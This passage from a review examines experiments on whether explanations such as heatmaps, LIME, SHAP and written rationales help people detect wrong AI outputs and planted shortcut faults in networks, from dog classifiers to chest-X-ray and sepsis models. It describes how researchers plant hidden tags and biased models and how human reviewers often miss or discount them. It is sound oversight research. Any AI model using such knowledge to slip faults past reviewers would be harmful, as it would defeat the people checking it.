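Overreliance is the finding that matters most for safety, but the evidence for it is harder to interpret than summaries suggest. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers with nearly 1,000 people. Two produce heatmaps, and the other two match parts of the picture to parts of training images. In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Participants found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

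Everyone in that task saw an explanation, so the 60 percent alone can't show that the explanations caused the belief. People may simply expect software to be right. The second task was a better test of how informative the explanations were. Participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation but without its label, and had to pick the correct one. They were right about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so the explanations contained some information but often not enough to identify the correct prediction. Participants still liked having explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

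The visual question-answering experiments by Ray and colleagues suggest that people tend to trust software when its heatmap is well placed. In one example, the question is "What kind of truck is this?" and the heatmap falls squarely on the truck, but the software answers "pickup" when the vehicle is a dump truck. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate predictions, but this tendency would have misled them here. The experiments don't cleanly prove that heatmaps cause trust, because Ray and colleagues compared groups of pictures after the fact, and pictures with sensible heatmaps may also have looked easier. Participants' predictions were more accurate on groups of pictures where the heatmap's position did indicate whether the answer was correct.

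An experiment can show that explanations cause overreliance only if it includes wrong outputs and a group that sees no explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, summarise earlier experiments of this kind, in which people and the AI were about equally good at the task. Explanations appeared to make people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The dog and object experiment may show some of the same effect. Heatmaps made little difference on the test set, where two thirds of the labels were wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the results for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions, with most of the labels right, people with heatmaps did better than people with confidence scores alone. This pattern would appear if heatmaps only made people more likely to accept a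 label, but leaving out the altered photographs could also have produced it.

Other experiments showed no such effect, or the opposite one. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, along with answers from an AI that got 40% of them wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
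| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations followed more of its right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones. They scored higher than the AI alone, which is rare in this literature. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the errors. But readers who accepted the explanations uncritically could not have made both improvements.

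In a separate experiment with 100 people, the language model's explanations seemed much less helpful for shape puzzles. People who read them corrected 16 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 percent for people who saw probabilities, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The likely reason for the contrast with the logic questions is that readers can compare an explanation with a question when both are in words, but a written account of a visual pattern is much harder to check.

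*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations made no difference to confidence, trust or reliance. The 208 participants read claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as was spent building it. Each claim came with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also read a justification of the verdict, a second read an account of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third got neither. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and participants used those 39 percent of the time with a justification, 32 percent with an account of the uncertainty and 36 percent with no explanation. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

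Warren and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Choosing to do more research is also easier than declaring the AI wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reprints the study as a chapter, so the two count as one result. Still, the experiment was careful and had more participants than most of those that found an effect, so it deserves as much weight as they do.

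### The cost of checking

The work it takes to find out that an output is wrong may help explain these results. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an explanation by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain, and that many won't bother if checking takes as much effort as doing the task.

They tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80 percent of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route through the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighting made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, 25 by 25. In mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the route unaided is tedious, people who saw the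 highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggestion.

The later studies varied the effort needed to check an explanation and the reward for a correct answer. Some explanations were laborious to follow, such as a route written out as "left, up, right, up", and explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. People who could earn more for a correct answer also accepted fewer wrong answers. In total, 731 people took part in the five studies.

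A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let c be the time it takes to check an output, p the probability the reviewer gives to its being wrong, and L the time she would lose by accepting a wrong one. She should check if

c < p × L

In an invented example, an engineer would lose 60 minutes to an undetected error and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of one. She expects to lose six minutes on average by skipping the check, so she won't do a check that takes ten. If an explanation cuts the check to two minutes, she does it, and overreliance falls. If the explanation instead leaves the checking time unchanged but reassures her, she might lower her estimate of the chance of an error to 5 percent. She then expects to lose only three minutes by skipping a check, so she skips four-minute checks she would have done without the explanation, and overreliance rises. Vasconcelos and colleagues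 designed their experiments to exclude the influence of trust as far as possible, so they tested the first effect but not the second.

The fact-checking result also fits this account. Warren and colleagues put the documents one click away, and 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked. Explanations replaced some of the checking, since 83 percent of participants who had only the documents opened everything, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the groups that also had explanations. People in those groups still did about as well, perhaps because they could open a document when an explanation seemed off. Several reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by comparing the explanations with the documents.

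Heatmaps for driving networks do badly by this standard. Anyone can see that a route goes through a wall, but detecting an unfaithful heatmap requires rerunning the network on an edited frame. An assessor who has only the file can't do that, so the heatmap doesn't make checking any easier for her and can only change p.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of heatmaps for images to find out what determines whether they help. Some benefits were found, but null results and harm were both common. The choice of heatmap method mattered little, which is consistent with a sham doing as well as Grad-CAM. The task mattered more. Müller separates tasks about the image (what breed is this dog?) from tasks about the AI (will it get this one right?). Heatmaps helped less often with tasks about the image, and when they did help, it was usually because the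 AI was right. In tasks about the AI, they usually helped when it was wrong.

The measured benefit of explanations also depends on the comparison group. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, people with good heatmaps beat unaided people by two years, but a prediction without a heatmap accounted for 1.6 of those years. Müller cites an earlier review which found that many kinds of explanation helped compared with no AI, but not compared with an AI that gave no explanations. A developer who reports that staff "perform better with our explanations" needs to state which group they were compared with.

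### From one output to a whole network

A safety reviewer's question is about the AI, and according to Müller, heatmaps help more often with questions of that kind. But they usually help when the output is wrong, and a defective network, such as the one that brakes for the billboard, may produce no wrong outputs in the frames the reviewer sees.

The shortcut network in the age experiment shows the difference between judging outputs and judging a network. On photographs whose backgrounds get brighter with age, a person who accepts the network's guess despite seeing its heatmap highlight the wall may well be right about the age, but approving that network for checking passports would be a serious mistake. Scoring only the guesses doesn't distinguish these two decisions, so researchers studying release decisions ask about the network itself.

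These experiments also contain far more errors than a safety case would. The AI was wrong on 20 percent of the mazes, 40 percent of the logic questions, half of the news claims and two thirds of the photographs of dogs and objects. Frequent mistakes give people a reason to stay alert that a reviewer working through several hundred correct detections doesn't have. She may therefore accept a rare wrong one more readily than these experiments suggest.

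Other differences suggest that an assessor would be less prone to overtrust than the participants were. She has hours to decide, while they had seconds or minutes. She also has much more to lose, and higher stakes made people more careful in the maze experiments. Training might also protect her, or it might make her surer of her first impression. Studies with clinicians address that question directly, while studies of passengers mostly measure whether people feel safe in the car.

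A reviewer can also ask for a different picture, such as a frame with a pedestrian and no billboard, which participants in the heatmap experiments could not do. Because the researchers chose every image, the experiments don't show whether a reviewer who has just seen forty reassuring heatmaps would think to ask for another.

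## Experiments in which people decide whether a model is fit for release

In a typical experiment on release decisions, researchers train a sound network and another with a fault they have planted, show people some outputs and explanations from each, and ask whether the network should go into use. (Planting faults is also a way to test real reviewers, as the section on blinded review explains.)

The experiments below only partly resemble an assessor's work. Participants judge models that identify dog breeds, spot buses or predict incomes. They see a small set of examples, and nobody holds them responsible for their decisions.

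If explanations cause overtrust here, people who see them should trust a defective network more than people who don't. In the two experiments below that allow this comparison, explanations lowered people's trust, though it is less clear whether they lowered it enough.

### Quality testers for a dog classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 percent had some experience of machine learning. Participants saw photographs of four breeds of dog at a time, each with the network's label and a heatmap. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

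One network was sound. Another had learned a shortcut, because each breed in its training photographs had its own background, with beagles in a canyon, pugs on a highway and Yorkshire terriers in a bamboo forest. Participants saw photographs with the same backgrounds, so this network could name the breed from the background alone.

Participants saw three kinds of heatmap. The first used the plain gradient described earlier. The second, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many copies of the picture with random noise added. The third, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients as the picture fades in from black.

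| Heatmap method | Sound network: median (mean) | Shortcut network: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

With the first two methods, people rated the shortcut network well below the sound one, but with Integrated Gradients they rated it slightly above the sound one. The paper reports no statistical test of that difference, so it may be due to chance. Either way, testers who saw the Integrated Gradients maps apparently could not tell the two networks apart.

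With each heatmap method, most participants explained their decision about the shortcut network by saying that the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. The heatmaps were probably accurate. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs by their backgrounds, and all 15 heatmap methods they tried emphasised the background. Although participants had the right information and read it correctly, some still recommended the shortcut network, and the group as a whole rejected it less firmly than it rejected networks with other faults.

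Those other faults all produced wrong labels. One network had been trained on random labels, another had its last layer reset to random values, and a third was tested on breeds absent from its training data. Participants rejected these networks (the medians for random labels were 1 or 2) and mostly cited the wrong labels as their reason, even though they also had heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people judge a network mainly by its predictions. They add that this may be because people know what dogs look like, and that testers might behave differently on an unfamiliar task.

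Explanations may be a reviewer's only warning of a problem with a driving network. When people had that kind of warning about the shortcut network, they became doubtful, but some still approved it.

The experiment can't show how much of the doubt came from the heatmaps, because every tester saw one. A tester might have become suspicious just from noticing that every pug was on a highway.

### A planted shortcut, with and without a warning

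Two years later, the same researchers added the missing comparison group. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. In their example, an engineer receives a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

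The researchers planted three shortcuts in networks that judged X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a slightly blurred background. For example, one network judged a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. To make it rely on the tag, the researchers pasted the tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty.

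They then had to confirm that the network had taken the bait. They did this with a *spurious score*. Take images without the tag that the network does not call "pre-puberty", add the tag, and count how often the answer changes to "pre-puberty":

score = P(network answers "pre-puberty" with the tag added | it gave another answer without the tag)

A network that scored above 0.85 counted as defective. A sound network had to score below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. "Sound" means only that the network ignores those three shortcuts, and it could still rely on a fourth that nobody planted.

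Before involving any people, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps themselves, using a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag, using plain gradient maps:

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network on a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
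| Sound network on a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Defective and sound networks on the same ordinary image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The first row shows that the defective network's maps point to the tag when there is one, but this is only somewhat encouraging given the second row. The sound network does not use the tag, yet its maps point there almost as strongly, and slightly more strongly on the dogs. A reviewer who saw red on the tag would have learned little about which network she had, because the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

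The third row covers the engineer's situation. She doesn't know about the tag, so she looks at ordinary images without one. If the two networks' maps look alike on those images, she has no way to notice the fault. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that she would not detect it from the maps. Their results support this less clearly than their text suggests, since similarity was weak or only just above weak for three of the four heatmap methods. (For the fourth, guided backpropagation, it was between 0.64 and 0.75.) Still, maps can differ without either looking suspicious, and the engineer has no sound version of her network for comparison. Two sound networks trained separately might also produce different maps. The paper doesn't report how much such maps differ, so we can't tell how much of the measured difference comes from the shortcut.

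The heatmaps failed to reveal the blur even when the researchers knew where to look. Their similarity to the correct map was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and data sets.

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, and asked them to rate dog classifiers for deployment on the same scale from 1 to 5. They told only a randomly chosen group that the network might rely on shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly an output responds to a concept the user supplies, such as floppy ears. A third group saw the training images that had most influenced the output, and a control group saw only the predictions.

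| Median rating | Sound, not warned | Defective, not warned | Sound, warned | Defective, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People given neither a warning nor an explanation rated the defective network 4, the same as the sound one. All three kinds of explanation lowered the defective network's rating to 3, and these differences were statistically significant. This is evidence against the simplest version of the overtrust theory, in which any explanation makes people more willing to approve a network. Heatmaps and TCAV scores left the sound network's rating at 4, so they helped people tell the two networks apart. Influential training images lowered both ratings to 3, so they made people more sceptical of both networks without helping them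 find the defect.

Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless call all three methods ineffective when people get no warning, because a 3 is the middle of the scale and not a rejection. How bad a 3 is depends on whether the network is released by default. If it goes into use unless somebody objects, an undecided tester lets it through. An independent assessor usually works the other way round. The developer must convince her, so she shouldn't approve if she remains undecided. By that standard, an explanation that moves people from 4 to 3 is valuable. The medians don't support a stronger conclusion, because they pool 30 machine-learning researchers with 52 people who had no familiarity with the subject, and don't show how many in each group would have approved.

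### Choosing the better of two networks

Sometimes people must choose which of two models to deploy. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recreated this choice with two networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correct labels and the other on photographs of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains, so the second was in effect a car detector.

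Participants, all with some experience of machine learning, studied 32 examples with each network's prediction and confidence. They then answered three questions about which network to deploy at a station and 12 about which was more likely to be right on a new photograph. Some saw heatmaps only with the examples, some also saw them with the new photographs, and some saw none.

The study included an ideal heatmap, which the researchers drew by rule instead of computing from the network. If a network detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular region if there was no vehicle. If the network didn't detect one, its map highlighted some other object. The difference between the two networks' maps always revealed the right answer, so these maps should have been about as helpful as a heatmap can be.

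People without heatmaps got 67.8 percent of the answers right. The figure was 75.6 percent with the ideal maps throughout and 72.2 percent with ideal maps on the examples only, but neither gain was statistically significant. SmoothGrad gave both the highest score, 80.0 percent when people saw it only while learning, and the lowest, 48.9 percent when they also saw it while answering. The lowest score was about what guessing would give, and it narrowly missed the threshold for significance (p = 0.010, where the correction for six comparisons required 0.0083).

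The study had 42 usable participants in seven groups, so each result comes from about six people, too few to rule out a useful gain from the ideal maps or any of the others. It is safer to conclude that people can miss the answer even when a map contains it. The researchers never told participants the rule, and participants varied widely in how they described what the maps meant.

Those descriptions also suggest that maps can both direct people's attention and distract them. Five of the 12 people with ideal maps mentioned that one network mistook cars and other vehicles for buses, compared with one of the six people without maps. The people with ideal maps understood that network better, but their choices didn't improve significantly.

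In a second task, participants had to predict whether blurring part of a photograph would change one network's answer. If the network had found no bus or train in the original photograph, blurring never made it find one. Five of six people without heatmaps described this simple pattern, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM heatmaps did. One of the 24 thought that the network looked for "streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". Im and colleagues found that people who had maps for every photograph tended to read each one separately, whereas those who had maps only for the examples more often matched new photographs to similar ones they had seen. An assessor who works through a safety case one heatmap at a time could similarly miss a pattern across the file.

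### Data scientists who saw the problem

Professionals might do better than university volunteers. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The explanations were charts of how each piece of information, such as age or education, affected the prediction. Six participants used a model simple enough to chart directly. The other five used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the pieces of information behind it.

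Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about faults they met at work, then planted several of these faults in the data. For example, they changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, and this produced a sharp spike at 38 in the charts. When asked about the relationship between age and income, four of the 11 participants identified the problem. Three noticed that the data included education twice, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under three names.

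When the researchers asked directly, 10 of the 11 did recognise that a model trained on 1994 data might not work well today. Spotting that fault requires knowledge of the world but no chart.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and some trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing suspicious things about it, and the researchers report that this also happened when they showed people manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to do this.

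This resembles the behaviour of the quality testers with the dog classifier, and of the participant in the age-guessing experiment who went along with a network despite a bad map. People noticed the warning and discounted it. For safety review, this may be a more serious problem than failing to see the warning, because better pictures won't fix it. But the 11 observed sessions don't show that the charts made participants lean towards deployment, since every participant had a tool. A data scientist who likes to ship models might have approved this one without any charts.

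Experience doesn't necessarily protect people from overtrust either. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, with SHAP charts to help them explore it. The experts started with hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively, while the novices let the charts guide them, which Naqvi and colleagues regard as a risk for overreliance. Yet the novices answered 80.9 percent of the questions about the data and the model correctly, compared with 74.2 percent for the experts, though with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance. The novices had looked through the charts more thoroughly, which helped them answer the questions. Participants did not have to decide whether the model was fit for release.

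### Wolves, huskies and snow

Experiments in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME provide contrary evidence. LIME works like occlusion, but it fits a simple formula to the changes in the output and can hide words in a text as well as parts of a picture.

The researchers built a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a husky on snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky.

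The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

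This is a large change in the right direction, and it came from heatmaps that showed people something not all of them had guessed. An explanation of a driving network would have served its purpose if a reviewer responded to a red patch on a billboard as these students responded to snow.

The experiment has weaknesses that would tend to exaggerate the benefit. The same people answered twice, and being asked again after seeing new material is itself a hint that the first answer was wrong. There was no sound classifier to judge, so an explanation that made students suspicious of everything would have scored just as well. Both mistakes also fitted the snow theory, which gave attentive students a clue before any explanation appeared. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, question whether the result would carry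 over from such a simple classifier, with an obvious bias, to more complex networks. (Their summary mistakenly has all ten predictions wrong.)

Another of the LIME experiments is closer to a release decision. Two classifiers sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christian and atheist ones. The first used features that wouldn't generalise, such as header information and authors' names, and scored 94.0 percent on test messages from the same groups. The researchers had removed many of these features from the second, which scored 88.6 percent. On religious and atheist websites, the first scored 57.3 percent and the second 69.0 percent, so anyone who chose by test score would have deployed the classifier that did worse there.

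Machine-learning non-experts recruited from an online labour market saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and mostly picked the better one. They did best when the messages explained were a varied set chosen by an algorithm rather than a random set. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that the researchers ran no significance tests and included no group without explanations, so nobody knows how well people would have chosen from the messages and predictions alone.

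Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people understand a network, but did not ask them to make a release decision. The 64 participants saw example photographs with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw heatmaps. They then predicted whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. People with heatmaps were right 60.7 percent of the time, a small improvement over the 55.1 percent for people without them (p = 0.045). In the experiments that *Sparks of Explainability* summarises, heatmaps helped in two of the three settings but not in the third.

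### Whether it helps to know what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues argue that the results conflict because most successes involved a shortcut that somebody already knew or suspected. On this view, an explanation can confirm a suspicion about something visible but is a poor way to discover an unexpected fault. Their tests of the methods themselves fit this view well. TCAV, for example, gave different results for sound and defective networks when the researchers supplied the tag as a concept, but they could detect no difference in the scores when they supplied only other concepts.

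In an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning lowered the defective network's median rating from 3 to 2 among people who saw TCAV scores. The researchers count only this combination as a rejection. Among people who saw heatmaps, the median was 3 with or without the warning. Those who got the warning but no explanation gave the defective network a 4 and the sound one a 3, so the warning alone did not help.

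The snow experiment doesn't fit very well either. Nobody told the students about the snow. Fewer than half mentioned it before seeing the explanations, and nearly all did afterwards, so the heatmaps raised the suspicion for about half of the class.

Two other conditions seem to matter at least as much. The shortcut has to be in the pictures people see, and the heatmap has to be computed for the output that the shortcut predicts. The snow was in the pictures, but an engineer looking at untagged X-rays can't see a heatmap highlight a tag. For visible shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues advise checking a suspected signal under both conditions. For the network that brakes for the billboard, this means computing heatmaps for the braking command on frames that show the billboard.

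People may also need to see that the shortcut leads to a mistake. The students saw a husky on snow labelled as a wolf, which made it obvious that the strange heatmap showed a fault. The testers of the dog classifier also saw heatmaps that highlighted the backgrounds, but the labels gave them no comparable reason to object, and many hesitated. This explanation is a guess, since none of these experiments varied whether people saw such a mistake while keeping the shortcut and the heatmaps the same. If it is right, an assessor would learn more from one frame in which the car brakes for a billboard on an empty road than from a hundred in which the red patch is slightly off the pedestrian.

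The person who chooses the explanations can influence both conditions. Researchers have shown that selected explanations can raise informed users' trust in a model they would otherwise reject.

An assessor who already suspects that the billboard makes the network brake has a better option than a heatmap, if she can have the network run. She can use the spurious score, which Adebayo and colleagues used to identify defective networks and which also works for driving. She could take 500 frames of clear road in which the network doesn't brake, have someone paste the billboard into each one, and count how often the network now brakes. If it brakes in 430 of them, the score is 0.86, which confirms her suspicion without her having to judge any images by eye.

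A shortcut is difficult to detect when nobody suspects it and it has no clear location in the image. Suppose that most of the footage of pedestrians came from one test car whose camera was slightly out of focus, and the network learned to brake more readily when the image is blurred. A reviewer would see a red patch on a slightly blurred pedestrian and have no reason to suspect that the blur affected the braking. The planted blur was a fault of this kind, and the heatmaps did not reveal it even though the researchers knew it was there.

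## Experiments with medical specialists

People in the release experiments often noticed a warning and discounted it, but an expert in the subject might take the same warning more seriously. Medicine is the best field for testing this because it has the most trials with qualified experts. In a typical trial, a doctor looks at a scan or a patient's notes, sees an AI's advice with or without an explanation, and makes a diagnosis. The researchers deliberately include some bad advice.

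A doctor can resist bad advice from an AI because she already knows the right answer, or because the explanation shows her that the AI is wrong. Someone reviewing a driving network needs explanations that show when the network is wrong. The medical trials provide much less evidence that explanations help doctors in this way than that doctors resist bad advice because they already know the right answer.

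### A heatmap that marked the wrong place

In a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

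The clinicians assessed two patients without a model's predictions and six with them. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap with each prediction.

The biased models relied on shortcuts. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

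| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions did far more harm than the standard ones did good. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, most of the harm from biased predictions without heatmaps came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have.

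Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. With the standard model, clinicians who saw heatmaps gained 1.5 points more than those who didn't, but the two confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

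Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the problem, because the biased models' heatmaps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. Any clinician knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, yet these experts didn't act on the implausible explanations. Their failure therefore differs from that of a reviewer who is persuaded by a plausible one, such as a heatmap with a red patch on a pedestrian.

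The clinicians saw the more informative kind of map but got little from it. They may not have looked at it closely, or they may not have understood what the colours meant. Jabbour gave some weight to the second reason when she told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means.

They may also have thought that odd maps are normal, in which case ignoring them was sensible. The trial's results don't distinguish between these reasons.

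The clinicians, whose median age was 34, answered a web survey. Radiologists might have done better, since these clinicians treat patients rather than interpret X-rays for a living. The researchers asked them only about the patients, so a clinician who had begun to doubt the model had no way to report that it was unfit for use.

### Words that are true of the X-ray

A rationale written in medical language can persuade a doctor. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared rationales with heatmaps when both the AI and its explanation could be wrong. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For every X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and 70 percent of its suggestions were right. Each participant saw 20 suggestions alone, 20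 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a rationale, and 20 with both.

The participants thought they were using four different AI models, but one network made all the suggestions. It first selected a finding, then generated a rationale from the image and that finding. It had learned to write from real radiology reports, so it could produce professional-sounding reasons for wrong findings as well as right ones.

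Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7. The ratings measured how accurately an explanation described the X-ray, not how accurately it described the network's reasoning. An explanation that correctly described a shadow in the left lung would therefore score well even if the network had ignored the shadow.

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, people who saw only a rationale were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Evidence of overreliance was clearest for wrong suggestions whose explanations contained comparatively accurate information. People were 10.1 points more likely to agree with these when they saw a rationale than when they saw no explanation.

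The same readiness to agree helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, people with rationales did 6.6 points better than those with heatmaps and 5.7 points better than those with both. Overall, people with rationales agreed with the AI 67.3 percent of the time, against an average of 63.8 percent in the other conditions. Rationales thus did harm mainly when the AI was wrong, and an average over all cases would have hidden this.

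Unlike people in some of the lay experiments, these doctors and students paid attention to what the explanations contained, especially when they included a heatmap. Wrong suggestions generally came with less accurate explanations, so an explanation's accuracy was a real clue to whether the AI was right. When this clue was correct, participants who saw both kinds of explanation were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw neither. But a heatmap made participants 4.9 points less accurate than no explanation did when the clue was misleading.

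The specialists' preferences were a poor guide to safety. On average, they ranked the model with rationales first and the model with heatmaps last, below the one with no explanations. They also thought the heatmap model was 17 percent less accurate than the rationale model, although the two were equally accurate. A developer who asked assessors which format they liked best might choose the one that leads assessors to accept the most errors.

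### Dangerous doses

Doctors can be good at rejecting bad advice without help from explanations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated hospital room, with a mannequin as the patient. Each physician treated six simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure.

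A large screen then showed the doses recommended by a fictitious AI, with four explanations around them. One described in words how much better the AI rated these doses than the alternatives, and another predicted their effect on the patient's risk of death. The third listed the five most important pieces of patient data, and the fourth showed the three most influential past cases. The physicians could then change their prescriptions. For two of the six patients, the AI recommended a dangerous overdose or underdose.

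The physicians rejected unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones. Eye-tracking glasses recorded an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance with so few people.

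Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not clearly protect the physicians from bad advice. But the researchers showed the same four explanations for a given patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so the explanations had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and could not have helped the physicians tell the two apart.

Physicians nevertheless gave the explanations an average usefulness rating of 3.2 out of 4. Their ratings of the four explanation types did not correlate with how much they had looked at each. The explanations may have been useful in some other way, but the ratings are no evidence that they helped with safety.

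The unsafe doses were intentionally extreme, and each physician could compare them with doses they had already chosen themselves. In an earlier experiment on choosing antidepressants, which Nagendran and colleagues cite, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations.

### How far experience protects

To measure how much radiologists defer to wrong advice, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20 percent for the least experienced, 25 percent for the moderately experienced and 45 percent for the most experienced. The experiment did not compare advice with and without explanations, so it provides only a baseline.

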